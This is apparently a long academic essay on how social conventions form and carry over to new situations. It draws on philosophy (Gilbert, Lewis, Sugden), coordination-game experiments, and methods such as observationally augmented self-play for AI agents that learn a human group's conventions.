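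Even at the ordinary roundabout, the lane does not settle who gives way when an arriving car meets one already on the ring. Sugden describes three rules that drivers have followed at crossroads in different times and places: the first car to reach the crossing keeps going, the driver on the less important road gives way, or the driver from the left gives way to the driver from the right.

At a clockwise roundabout, cars on the ring come from the arriving driver's right, so she waits under the last of these rules. Under the rule about importance, what she does depends on whether people consider the ring more important than the roads that feed it. A learner that had watched only crossroads where all three rules gave the same result could not tell which one to extend to the roundabout.

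### Why rationality does not settle it

Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that rationality gives people no reason to continue a practice in a particular way, even when that way stands out to everyone.

In her example, a kidnapper has locked two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. While they wait, they both hear a radio announcer describe the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red.

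Red now stands out, and Sally and Joe each know that it stands out to the other. Sally should press red if Joe will, but when she reasons from his side, she finds only that he should press red if she will. However often she repeats this reasoning, she can't conclude that he will press red. Assigning probabilities doesn't help either, because neither the payoffs nor Joe's rationality makes him more likely to press red than blue.

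The philosopher Jane Heal suggested that people have a good reason to choose the option that stands out, since choosing it is the only reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that any colour would work equally well if both captives pressed it. She adds a case in which the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red then stands out more than ever, but neither has any reason to press it.

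Gilbert left precedent out of this example because it raises issues of its own, but she says she had already used the same type of argument against it. If Sally and Joe had both pressed red successfully yesterday, Sally should press it today only if Joe will, and she would still have to work out whether he will.

The most ambitious attempt to find a purely rational solution, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection, reaches a similar result. When two friends need to choose the same restaurant and don't care which, the theory has each of them choose at random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

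Gilbert's argument seems right, but it is about agents who know only the payoffs, that the others are rational, and which option stands out. She deliberately excludes any knowledge of how people usually behave. In her view, people choose what stands out because they feel an unreasoned pull towards it, and once they know that others feel it too, they have good reason to follow it.

If a machine joining a human group has learned that people press red, pressing red is its best response, whether or not it shares their inclination to choose it. Coordination is harder for two artificial agents that know nothing about each other, and their designers have turned to arguments from symmetry instead.

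### Shared standards of inference

Lewis had a more detailed account of how precedent produces matching expectations, and Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden reconstructed it formally in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). They thought game theorists had overlooked some of its best features because the ideas of common knowledge and convention had reached the field through other, later writers. Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, illustrates this kind of model with two friends who want to have lunch together. They have always gone to McDonald's, and Wendy's would suit them just as well. The reasoning needs four premises:

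1. Each friend has reason to believe that they have always gone to McDonald's.
2. This history gives each of them reason to believe that the other knows about it.
3. It also indicates to each of them that the other will go to McDonald's today.
4. Each has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence.

The first and third premises imply that each friend expects to find the other at McDonald's. Together with the second and fourth, they also let each friend conclude that the other expects to find *him* there, and he can repeat this step as often as he likes.

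The reconstruction depends mostly on its last premise, which Lewis didn't derive from rationality. He relied on people actually sharing their standards of inference, or nearly enough. The reconstruction therefore doesn't refute Gilbert's argument, but adds what her captives lacked. It also explains why the equilibrium condition could not be enough for a new case. If the office had moved, two friends who both understood the game perfectly would still miss each other if one extended the pattern as "we go to McDonald's" and the other as "we go to the place nearest the office".

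Schönherr objects that the argument undermines itself. If I know that you are predicting my behaviour from our history, I can use that prediction alone to work out where you will go. Our history then stops being a reason for my prediction about you, much as a chair's looking red stops being evidence of its colour once I learn that the light is red. He proposes that each person first use the precedent, while suspending judgement about what the other expects, and only then consider the other's reasoning.

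This matters less for a machine that estimates how likely people are to take each action. Schönherr's argument is about all-or-nothing belief, and he leaves open whether it carries over to probabilities. In any case, a learner that observes the group from outside can predict what people will do from their past behaviour, without working out what they expect the learner to do.

Some of the standards people use are open to reasoning, and here understanding conventions does help. Sugden imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has had four calls cut off. Each time he was the caller, he called back, and the connection resumed. He can reject "I call back", which may be the first description that comes to mind, because a whole town is unlikely to have a rule about him personally. A rule based on length of residence, for example, would also fit, but it would work badly unless people knew a lot about one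 another, and the actual rule has worked every time. "The caller calls back" uses information that both parties always have.

Sugden adds two points from evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviour spreads through a population. Inefficient conventions are more likely to lose out to rivals, and a practice has a head start if people already follow it to some extent by accident. When a phone call is cut off, the original caller has the other person's number to hand, so his attempts to call back would succeed more often even before there was a convention.

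Unlike a pure imitator, an equilibrium learner could make all of these inferences from the payoffs and a little knowledge of the population. An imitator's training might still lead it to favour the same rule. The payoffs alone don't determine the rule, but they can make some extensions much less plausible than others.

### The descriptions players use

In Sugden's model of how conventions begin, the features people notice determine which conventions are possible. Members of a large population meet at random and play the telephone game, in which both earn 1 if exactly one of them calls back after their call is cut off. If they see each game only as "me and another person", the population settles into calling back half the time, and half of all broken calls are not restored.

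Once people distinguish between the caller and the person called, this state becomes unstable. If callers happen to ring back slightly more often, the people they called do better by waiting. That makes ringing back more worthwhile for callers, and the population moves towards a convention that the caller rings back. A small initial difference in the other direction would lead to the opposite convention, in which the person called rings back.

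The philosopher Brian Skyrms concluded from models of this kind that chance selects the convention and that no option needs to stand out. Sugden disagrees, because real situations have so many features that an accidental pattern may disappear long before anyone spots it. He compares two versions of Oberlin. In one, the caller called back in 90% of last month's broken calls. In the other, 90% followed a rule that the caller called back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and the person called did so on other days. The patterns are equally regular, but only the first is likely to become a convention, because hardly anyone would see the second as a pattern worth continuing.

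In the economist Michael Bacharach's model of games, players choose among options as they describe them, and they can describe them only by the features that come to mind. For example, suppose two players win if they open the same box out of ten, one of which has a scratch. If neither player sees any difference between the boxes, both can only pick at random, and they match a tenth of the time.

A player who has noticed the scratch has a new option, "open the scratched box". If the other player noticed it too and opens that box, they are certain to match. If there is only a 50% chance that the other player noticed it, and he otherwise picks at random, opening the scratched box succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, compared with 0.05 for any particular unscratched box.

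The philosopher David Gauthier had earlier suggested something similar, that players could redescribe a coordination problem as a choice between the option that stands out and a random pick. Gilbert replied that nobody has a reason to redescribe the problem unless he expects the other player to do so too. Bacharach's version avoids this objection because people don't choose what they notice. But a player who has noticed the scratch still needs a reason to think that others who noticed it will use it. Bacharach's answer was team reasoning, in which players ask which plan would be best for them as a team and then carry out their own parts.

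Framing is a problem for a machine even when it knows the rules and payoffs exactly. The engineer who writes a driving simulator decides which features it represents. If the simulator records positions and speeds but not which road looks more important, the learner can't consider the rule that drivers on the less important road give way. If the simulator records far more than people notice, the learner will find thousands of regularities that no driver has ever followed.

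### What people would have agreed to

*Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) proposes another theory, that people coordinate by "virtual bargaining". They do what they would have agreed to do if they could have discussed it, provided that the outcome would be obvious to everyone involved.

The simplest illustration is a game called Hi–Lo, in which two players separately choose "Hi" or "Lo". They earn $10 each if both choose Hi, $1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and if each player tries to simulate the other, they face the same regress as Sally and Joe. But if they discussed it, they would immediately agree on Hi, so they can both choose Hi without the discussion.

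Virtual bargaining does not always mean choosing the largest total. The formal version begins with *feasible* agreements, from which neither player could depart to his own advantage and the other's loss. Among these, it selects the one with the largest value of

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two players get under the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without one. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, discuss a choice between an outcome that pays 10 and 1 and another that pays 5 each. The first has the larger total, but they think that the second player would never accept it. If both players get nothing without an agreement, the formula gives 10 for the lopsided outcome and 25 for the equal one.

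A feasible agreement doesn't have to be an equilibrium. Misyak and Chater devised a game in which each player can cooperate, defect, or give up 1 point to cooperate with a booby trap attached, which leaves a defecting opponent with −100. The only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives them 20 each. If both set traps, they get 29 each. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could save a point by leaving out the trap, but leaving it out wouldn't hurt the other player. In their experiment, people's choices fitted virtual bargaining well but not the equilibrium prediction. If real groups have practices like this, a learner that considers only equilibria will never identify them.

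Virtual bargaining provides the missing reason to expect the better equilibrium at the roundabout. Drivers who imagined a meeting about the new junction would see that everyone would vote for clockwise.

The theory is less useful when the payoffs favour neither option, as when two people must decide who calls back, because its formal definition uses only payoffs and ignores the options' appearance and names. Misyak and colleagues suggest that a precedent can break the tie if it is common knowledge. They predict that people will be less inclined to rely on a precedent if they know their partner has a poor memory. They also distinguish relying on a precedent from a simple habit of repeating what worked, which people might carry over to a stranger who knew nothing about the earlier success. Experiments on transfer can distinguish reliance on precedent from this habit.

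Misyak and colleagues acknowledge that a new situation usually resembles several old ones, whose precedents may conflict. They suggest that people may have to bargain virtually over which precedent applies, much as lawyers argue over earlier cases. But if drivers imagine discussing whether a roundabout is more like a bend or a crossroads, they will agree only if they find similar resemblances convincing.

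### Learning what a group finds similar

All these replies to Gilbert draw on something besides payoffs and rationality. Lewis needed shared standards of inference, Bacharach needed features that come to mind for both players, and virtual bargaining needs a discussion whose result is obvious to everyone. To extend a convention to a new case, a learner likewise needs to judge which cases are alike much as the group does.

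A learner that extends a convention differently from everyone else is wrong, even if its extension is sensible. Sugden points out that Kepler noticed that planets move in ellipses partly because ellipses were familiar to scientists of his day, and that scientists with other ideas of what stands out might have found the same physics by another route. The planets would have moved the same way whatever anyone noticed, whereas what people notice about a convention helps determine what they do next.

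The learner's own sense of what stands out may be enough for it to recognise that *some* convention exists. If drivers chose sides by tossing coins, ten cars in a row would all keep to the same side only once in 512 times, so a learner that sees ten cars on the left can be fairly confident that this is not a coincidence. But those ten cars provide little information about how the practice extends to other cases.

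*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate her past and future selves. Someone who always leaves her keys in the blue bowl will probably extend the habit to a new flat in a way her later self can guess, because both selves already have much the same standards of similarity. Strangers with a common culture have some of this advantage. A machine has it only to the extent that its design or training has given it similar standards.

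An AI system could try to learn standards of similarity from the group's behaviour, but any finite record of how people have extended their practices fits many standards, just as any finite record of calls fits many rules. The system therefore has to start with some preference among standards, which the group's behaviour can only refine.

A learner can still draw on the group's other conventions. A group that keeps left on roads has probably also had to decide how to walk on footpaths, cycle through parks and queue on escalators. Each decision is evidence about what its members treat as alike, and a standard that predicts many of them is a better guide to the roundabout than one that fits only the straight road. Knowing the payoffs can narrow the candidate standards further, as it did for the newcomer in Oberlin. But a learner given only the rules of driving and some recordings of straight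 roads has hardly any of this evidence, and premise 3 is weakest in that case.

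## Experiments on how people form and transfer conventions

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how people extend their conventions to new cases. In a typical study, participants play a coordination game for money until a convention forms. The experimenters then change the payoffs, the labels on the actions or the membership of the group, and see what carries over.

Participants in such a study may reason about the new game, copy what they or others did before, or adapt by repeating actions that worked well and dropping those that didn't. These processes often lead to the same choice, and some of the best-known experiments can't distinguish between them.

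### How groups end up in poor equilibria

In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published a study of the weak-link game, also known as the minimum-effort game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest pick. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, used a version in which a player who picks *x* in a group whose lowest pick is *m* earns, in dollars,

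$$0.60 + 0.20\,m - 0.10\,x.$$

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group picks it. The higher equilibria pay everyone more but are riskier, since a player who picks 7 earns only $0.10 if somebody else picks 1.

Camerer and Knez also summarise the 1990 results. In seven sessions with groups of 14 to 16, at least 80% of players chose 1 or 2 by the tenth round. Pairs did far better. Both players chose 7 in only one of 14 pairs at the start, but in 12 by the seventh round. In an earlier experiment by Camerer and Knez, groups of three reached 7 in only four of 20 cases.

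Players who understand the game can still pick low numbers, because a larger group requires more confidence in each of the others, as in a stag hunt with many hunters. If a player thinks that each of the others will independently pick either 7 or 1, then in a pair, 7 is the better choice once he is more than 50% confident that his partner will pick it. In a group of 16, he needs to be over 95% confident in each of the others.

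This calculation explains why large groups are fragile, but not why they drift downwards over several rounds. Crawford (1991) argued in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the usual refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain the pattern, and proposed that players adapt while uncertain about what the others will do. This also fits the pairs, most of which had to learn to play 7.

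The same three economists later studied a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice. *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2017) reports that the median in later rounds was the same as in the first round. Anyone who saw the first round could therefore have predicted which of the seven equilibria the group would reach, which a player could not have done by working out the equilibria in advance.

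### Names that spread without a plan

Conventions can form even when no one can see what the whole group is doing. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli paired people online, showed both partners the same picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, then moved on to another partner. They saw only the results of their own rounds, didn't know how many people were playing, and earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole population.

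When the experimenters let any player meet any other, a single name took over. When players kept meeting the same few neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network. Both results would occur if players just reused names that had worked and sometimes adopted a partner's name, so the experiment supports adaptation and copying rather than reasoning about the population. It also shows that the pattern of contact can determine whether there is one convention to learn or several. Researchers have since run similar naming games with language models.

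### Focal points

People can also coordinate with no history, by choosing an option that stands out. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked two groups of participants the same questions. One group could answer however they liked, while the other tried to match an unknown partner's answers. When asked to name a flower, about 35% of the first group and 67% of the second said "rose". When asked for a positive number, 11% of the first group chose 7, their most common answer, while 40% of the second group chose 1.

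The switch from 7 to 1 is the more informative result, because 7 would have remained the most popular number if people had written down whatever came to mind. Many seem to have looked for a number that another person would also see as the obvious solution. They had no past outcomes to adapt to and nobody to copy, so this is fairly good evidence of reasoning, although the reasoning depends on a shared sense of what is obvious.

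Small differences in payoffs can undo this kind of coordination. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked players to choose between the labels X and Y. When a match on either label paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time. When a match on X instead paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and a match on Y did the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if both players chose at random.

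With the ten-cent difference, most players chose the label that favoured their partner, so they failed to match. When the difference was larger, most chose the label that favoured themselves, and they still matched less than half the time. An observer who had learned from the first game that people choose X would have predicted the second badly. Recalculating the equilibria with the new payoffs would not have helped, because matching on either label was an equilibrium in both games. The observer would have needed to know how people react to a slight inequality.

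### Stag hunts with changing payoffs and labels

In a study published in 2000, Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio made it hard for players to repeat a familiar action. Groups played 75 rounds of the stag hunt. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) reused the games with slightly smaller payments and describe them in *Coordination and Transfer*. The risky action, which corresponds to hunting stag, was worth 370 points if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. The safe action was worth *y* points whatever the other player did, and *y* changed every round to a random number between 1 and 369. The experimenters also added a random bonus of up to 50 points to every payoff and randomly swapped the positions of the two actions on the screen.

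A player who expected his partner to choose by tossing a coin would value the risky action at 185 points, so he should take the risk when *y* is below 185 and play safe when it is above. Economists call this rule risk dominance, and the standard view at the time was that groups playing a fixed stag hunt would converge on it. Rankin and his colleagues found instead that whenever a convention emerged, it was to take the risk for the higher joint payoff, even in rounds where *y* was large.

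Cooper and Van Huyck got the same result with 12 groups of eight. In the first round, participants chose the risky action 51% of the time. In the last 15 rounds, eight of the 12 groups chose it at least 80% of the time, and four of those groups chose it every time. No group converged on playing safe or on risk dominance.

Players could not have done this by copying a position on the screen or a familiar payoff. They had to identify the action by its role in the game, as the one that is best if both players choose it. But they didn't need to reason it out each time. A player who already saw the actions this way could learn the convention by ordinary adaptation, because the risky action kept yielding good payoffs.

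### A bet about transfer

When Van Huyck presented the stag hunt results, David Cooper asked whether a group that had learned this convention would apply it to the weak-link game. Van Huyck thought it would, but Cooper thought play would collapse. In a single session, two groups of eight learned to take the risk in the stag hunts and then played the weak-link game, where both quickly converged on the cautious equilibrium.

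Cooper won, but the two agreed that the test had been too demanding. A player who thinks each of the others has an 80% chance of following the convention can be 80% confident of his one partner in a stag hunt. In an eight-person weak-link game, he needs all seven others to follow it, which has only a 21% chance of happening. The convention may therefore have transferred to most of the players even though the group failed to coordinate on it.

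Cooper later ran a more forgiving test. Eight players each picked a number from 1 to 7 and tried to match a target set by the other seven. In some rounds the target was the others' lowest number, in some their second lowest, and so on up to the highest. A player who picked *x* when the target was *t* earned

$$120 + 20t - 10(x-t)^2$$

points. All seven numbers were again equilibria, with everyone earning 140 points at 1 and 260 at 7. The game had different actions, payoffs and numbers of players from the stag hunt, so a player had no obvious action to carry over. The participants did know that they were still with the same seven people.

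The 12 groups with stag hunt experience picked higher numbers than 14 groups without it. Most of the difference came in rounds where the target was one of the others' lower numbers, which is where inexperienced groups did worst. Among the 12, those that had taken the risk more often in the stag hunts also picked higher numbers. Players' choices in their first stag hunt didn't predict what they did later, which suggests that the groups had learned something and had not just started out with bolder members. The statistical evidence linking risk-taking in the stag hunts to higher numbers is modest, with a p-value of 0.06 after correction for the small number of groups.

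This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that people can carry a general principle from one game to another that looks different. Cooper and Van Huyck leave open whether players learned to choose the best equilibrium or to do what is best for everyone, even when that is not an equilibrium. Other work gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found that experience of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas made people more generous in dictator games. In a dictator game, one person divides money and the other has no decision to make, so there is no equilibrium to select.

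The same study also found transfer that hurt the players. In another 18 groups, the rule for the target stayed the same for all 42 rounds, and the average choice rose from 4.27 in the first seven rounds to 5.16 by the end. When the rule changed every round, the average fell from 4.22 to 4.12. Players tended to choose a higher number after a round with a high target, and this effect was about as strong after a large rule change as after a small one. They seem to have adapted with only a very rough sense of which games were alike. Cooper and Van Huyck suggest that an obvious break between two games, like the one after the stag hunts, may prompt people to think about general principles.

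### Precedents and labels

In most other transfer experiments, the efficient action has the same label in both games, which makes copying harder to rule out. In *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games* (2001), an early version of a paper published in 2005, Devetag had groups of seven play a "critical mass" game before the weak-link game. Players again picked numbers from 1 to 7. In the basic version, a player who picked 5 earned 5 points if at least five people picked it and nothing otherwise. The other numbers worked the same way. A second version gave extra points for each additional person who picked the same number. Groups find it easier to reach 7 in these games because some high numbers can still earn points when one cautious player picks a low one.

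Of the 12 groups that played a critical mass game first, seven reached the efficient equilibrium. Six of those seven then reached it in the weak-link game, but only one of the other five did. None of the 11 groups that started with the weak-link game reached it there, and ten of them finished with at least one player choosing 1.

Devetag did not reshuffle the groups between games, so a group's success in the second game might reflect the people in it. Players weren't simply repeating their last number, since only 33% of all participants made the same choice in the last round of the first game and the first round of the second. Only one group carried the efficient equilibrium over immediately, while the others rebuilt it over several rounds. Succeeding together once seems to have made players more willing to try again.

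Bad precedents had less consistent effects. When groups began with the weak-link game and failed, four out of five then quickly reached the best equilibrium in the basic critical mass game. In the version with extra pay for additional matches, only one group in six did. Devetag tentatively suggests that groups recovered because the earlier game had paid more points, so anything short of the best outcome in the new game felt like a loss. If that is right, transfer depends on what players are used to earning as well as on which equilibrium they have learned.

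Camerer and Knez tested the effect of labels directly. Pairs of students played five rounds of the weak-link game and then five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In both games, players chose a number from 1 to 7. In the dilemma, each player earned $2.10 if both chose 7 and $1.50 if both chose 1, but either could gain ten cents by lowering their own number by one, whatever the other did. After the weak-link game, 71% of players chose 7 in the first round of the dilemma. In a control group that played the dilemma twice, 15% chose 7 in the first round of the first game and 30% in the first round of the second.

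Other pairs played a dilemma with only three actions, which were the old 1, 4 and 7 relabelled as 1, 2 and 3. The most cooperative action was therefore called 3, a fairly low number in the game they had just finished. Half of these players began by cooperating fully, compared with 29% and 42% in the two rounds of the matching control, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Camerer and Knez conclude that transfer works best between games with similar descriptions. Before the first round of the seven-action dilemma, 20 of 24 players guessed that their partner would choose 7, so they weren't only repeating a personal habit. They may have understood the precedent as "we choose 7", whereas the experimenters had in mind "we do what is best for both of us". These two rules lead to different choices only if the actions are renumbered.

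However, the evidence for the effect of labels is weaker than it looks. The weak-link experience raised cooperation by 41 percentage points with the old labels and by 8 points with the new ones, compared with a second game in the control groups. These gains differ by 33 points, with a standard error of about 20, roughly calculated from the number of participants. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large effect of labels or almost none. Cooper and Van Huyck's later result shows that people can sometimes transfer a convention even when the actions have no common labels.

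### When payoffs override precedent

Duffy and Fehr kept the labels the same and changed a single payoff. They divided 140 students into groups of ten and paired them at random each round. Every player chose X or Y:

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| You choose X | 20 | 0 |
| You choose Y | *T* | 10 |

When *T* is 10 or 15, the game is a stag hunt, and both matching outcomes are equilibria. When *T* is 25 or 30, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and Y earns more in any single round. Participants took turns rolling a die after each round, and the game continued unless the die came up six. If players expect enough future rounds, a group can in theory sustain X as an equilibrium in the dilemma too, because a player who chooses Y may lead others to choose Y, including against him in later rounds.

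Players usually chose X when *T* was 10 and rarely when it was 30, whichever game they played first, so they did not simply keep to their earlier convention. In the groups that started with *T* at 10, players chose X 99% of the time. They chose it 7% of the time after *T* rose to 30, and nearly 100% of the time when *T* returned to 10. In the groups that started with *T* at 30, players chose X 11% of the time, then 99% when *T* fell to 10, and 9% when it returned to 30.

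Players began changing their choices before they had seen how the new game would go. In the first round after *T* rose from 10 to 30, only 40% chose X, and in the first round after *T* fell from 30 to 10, 90% did. Players also revised their expectations of one another. Since the actions, labels and group had stayed the same, neither copying nor adaptation can explain the immediate shift, so players must have taken the payoffs into account.

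The exceptions were two of the 14 groups, in which a habit of choosing Y carried over into or out of the dilemma. In both, *T* changed by only 10 points. No group kept an efficient precedent when it moved to the dilemma. This seems to contradict Camerer and Knez, but their participants kept the same partner, while Duffy and Fehr's met someone new each round. A player has more reason to trust a person he has succeeded with. Even with fixed partners, only nine of Camerer and Knez's 24 players were still choosing 7 in the last round.

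Together, the two studies suggest that people rely on precedent mainly when the payoffs alone don't determine what to do. When the incentive to break with an established practice becomes strong enough, people expect each other to notice it.

### Bringing in a newcomer

In the experiments described so far, the groups kept the same members, but an AI system joining a team is a new member. Camerer and Knez ran a small experiment with human newcomers. Four pairs played five rounds of the weak-link game, and by the end all were choosing 7. A third person, who had been sitting out, then joined each pair. The experimenters told the newcomer everything the pair had done, and the pair knew this. All four groups of three chose 7 in every round. Of seven groups that had started with three members, only one did as well by the fifth round.

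Camerer and Knez report that Roberto Weber built groups of 12 by adding people one at a time. If a group grew slowly enough and each newcomer learned its history, it played far more efficiently than groups that were large from the start. Participants who controlled the rate of growth themselves tended to add people too fast.

The newcomers had both the payoffs and a record of the group's behaviour, the same information an equilibrium learner receives. But an imitator would also have chosen 7, so their success doesn't show whether they learned the equilibrium or copied the group. Their success also required the existing members to cooperate. A pair that doubted whether the newcomer knew its history would have had good reason to lower its numbers, so whether the group knows what a newcomer has learned may matter as much as whether he has learned it.

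### Reversing a signal

*Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) provides the clearest case of people changing a convention by reasoning. Two players looked at three boxes from opposite sides. Each box held either a banana, which both players wanted, or a scorpion, which both wanted to avoid. Only the sender could see inside the boxes, and only the receiver could open them, one for each axe available. The sender could communicate only by placing white tokens on the boxes.

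The natural convention is to put a token on a box that holds a banana. The critical scene, however, had two bananas, one scorpion, two axes and only one token. If the sender marks a banana, the receiver can open that box but must then guess between the other two, so the players get one and a half bananas on average and have a 50% chance of finding the scorpion. If the sender marks the scorpion and the receiver understands, they get both bananas.

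The receiver could understand this only if he knew how many bananas there were. Both players could normally see the number from shadows on the ground, but in some scenes a wall hid the shadows from the receiver. He then couldn't tell whether there were two bananas or one, and when there was one, senders almost always marked it. Other scenes had a second token, so the sender could mark both bananas. Others had only one axe, so the receiver needed to find only one banana.

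The first experiment had 22 students, who met a randomly chosen partner in each of 64 rounds and saw what was in the boxes they opened. The second had 16 senders and 16 receivers, who took part on different days and got no feedback.

| Scene (always two bananas and one scorpion) | Senders marking the scorpion, with feedback | Senders marking the scorpion, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One token, two axes, shadows visible | 91% | 56% |
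| Same, but with two tokens | 2% | 0% |
| Same, but a wall hides the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| Same, but with one axe | 32% | 38% |

In the first experiment, most players used the reversed meaning the first time they met the critical scene, so they hadn't learned it by trial and error. Copying can't explain it either, because tokens more often marked bananas. Misyak and colleagues think the players jointly inferred the most sensible convention from what they both knew. This explanation is close to virtual bargaining, which Misyak and Chater had proposed two years earlier.

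Without feedback, the inference was much less reliable. Receivers acted on the reversed meaning in 45% of critical scenes, so a randomly paired sender and receiver would both have used it only about a quarter of the time. Receivers also used it about as often when they had only one axe and needed it less. People can reverse a convention by reasoning alone, but many don't, and seeing the results probably helps a group settle on the new meaning.

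The experiment also raises a difficulty for behavioural cloning. If all the recordings showed scenes with plenty of tokens, a clone would learn that a token means a banana, and would open the scorpion's box in the critical scene. It could learn when the meaning reverses from enough recordings of the other scenes, but these players learned this with hardly any experience of the game.

### Commitment and suspicion

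People may also come to feel bound by a convention. In *How History and Convention Create Norms* (2010), Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone let groups coordinate repeatedly and then gave the members an incentive to deviate. They concluded that a history of coordination can give a convention normative force, making people reluctant to break it even when they would gain. An observer who knew only the monetary payoffs would therefore predict too many breaches. This reluctance evidently has limits, since Duffy and Fehr's players were much less loyal to their old practice.

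In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (2026), Dominik Atella-Suri and Sebastian Kube had people play a weakest-link game and a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a common pot. They studied only participants who could not use AI themselves. Those who knew that other members of their group were allowed to consult it chose lower effort in the first game and contributed less in the second. They also felt more distant from the others, expected less from them, and thought a lower level of effort was appropriate.

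The share of people who matched their effort to what others did stayed about the same. That fits the idea that people still responded to one another in the usual way but had become more pessimistic. In a weak-link game, such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because one member who lowers their effort reduces what everyone else can earn. An artificial team member could therefore learn a group's convention correctly and still weaken it by joining.

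### From people to artificial learners

These experiments give reason to doubt that past behaviour alone or payoffs alone can predict how a human group will play a new game. A system trained only on choices from Duffy and Fehr's stag hunt would have predicted that people would keep choosing X in the dilemma, and would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten. A system that only calculated equilibria would have had no basis for predicting that ten cents would stop people from coordinating on X, or that a group's first round would permanently fix its median. A system meant to work with people probably needs the payoffs, the group's history and some model of how people perceive both.

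These studies also weaken the assumption that a group will carry over the equilibrium it has learned to a new game. Efficient precedents spread to new games more readily than bad ones in some of the studies, but did not spread at all in others. A machine that joins a group after a change in the rules should treat the old convention as evidence of how people will act and keep observing what they do, particularly if the change has given them a reason to abandon the convention.

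But the experiments don't show that an artificial equilibrium learner would generalise better than an artificial imitator. The players in the economic games could all see the payoffs, so nobody compared people who knew the game with people who had only watched it. In a direct test, researchers would show two sets of newcomers the same recordings of a group, explain the payoffs to only one set, and then change the game. If those who knew the payoffs fitted in better, that would be evidence for premise 3 in people, and the same design would work with machines.

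Even then, the result might not apply to machines. Human participants already know many other conventions and have a good sense of what strangers will find obvious. When they choose the number 1, or see that a lone token must mark the scorpion, they are using knowledge that the payoff table doesn't contain. Giving a machine the same table would not give it that knowledge. A network trained on human behaviour might have more of it than a learner that had only solved games.

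## Finding a group's equilibrium from a few observations

According to premise 2, a learner that knows it is looking for an equilibrium can find the group's equilibrium from few observations. Researchers can test this with artificial agents by giving them all the recordings but only some of them the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in three small games, and other researchers have since applied similar methods to board games with human opponents and to simulated city traffic.

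### Adding observations to self-play

Searching for the equilibrium that best explains the recordings is impractical in all but small games, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use a shortcut they call observationally augmented self-play. The learner simulates a whole group, including stand-ins for its future partners, and trains every member by self-play. It also pulls each simulated member towards the actions that its real counterpart took. If *Jᵢ* is the average reward of member *i*, training tries to increase

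$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(s,a).$$

The first term is the ordinary self-play objective. The second is the behavioural cloning objective, which makes self-play more likely to settle on the group's equilibrium. The second term's weight, λ, is 1 in all three games.

The cloning term can also distort the game. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. They are in equilibrium only if all choose A or all choose B. If the cloning term makes one agent match recordings of A regardless of the payoffs, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that shrinking λ to zero during training would prevent this, though a constant λ caused no visible problems in their experiments.

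### Why the observations help

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a result about a simpler kind of training called best-response dynamics, in which two players take turns switching to a best response to the other's policy. The starting policies determine which equilibrium the players reach. The set of starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. In this version, the learner uses the observations only once, to overwrite its random starting policy in the states that the observations cover.

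For example, suppose two drivers share a circular road with three stretches, and a policy specifies which side to drive on in each. A driver earns 1 for every stretch where both use the same side and loses 1 each time he changes sides during a lap. If his partner drives on the left for two stretches and on the right for the third, he earns 2 by staying on the left throughout. Copying her exactly would earn only 1, because he would change sides twice. His best response is to stay on whichever side she uses more, so a starting policy with at least two lefts leads to the left-hand convention, and any other starting policy leads to the right-hand one.

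Four of the eight possible starting policies keep left on at least two of the three stretches, so a learner that starts at random has a 50% chance of learning the convention of a group that keeps left. After seeing one car keep left on the first stretch, the learner fails only if it starts with right on both of the others, so its chance rises to 75%. Seeing cars keep left on two different stretches makes success certain.

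The theorem generalises this example. Observations from an equilibrium never shrink its basin of attraction, and there is always at least one observation that enlarges it. The main assumption is a form of strategic complements, in which the closer one player's policy is to a convention, the closer the other's best response is to it. This holds on the circular road, where one driver keeping left more often never makes keeping left less attractive to the other. It can fail when following part of a convention is worse than following none of it. For example, a driver who flashes his headlights as the locals do, but doesn't then give way, teaches other people to distrust the signal.

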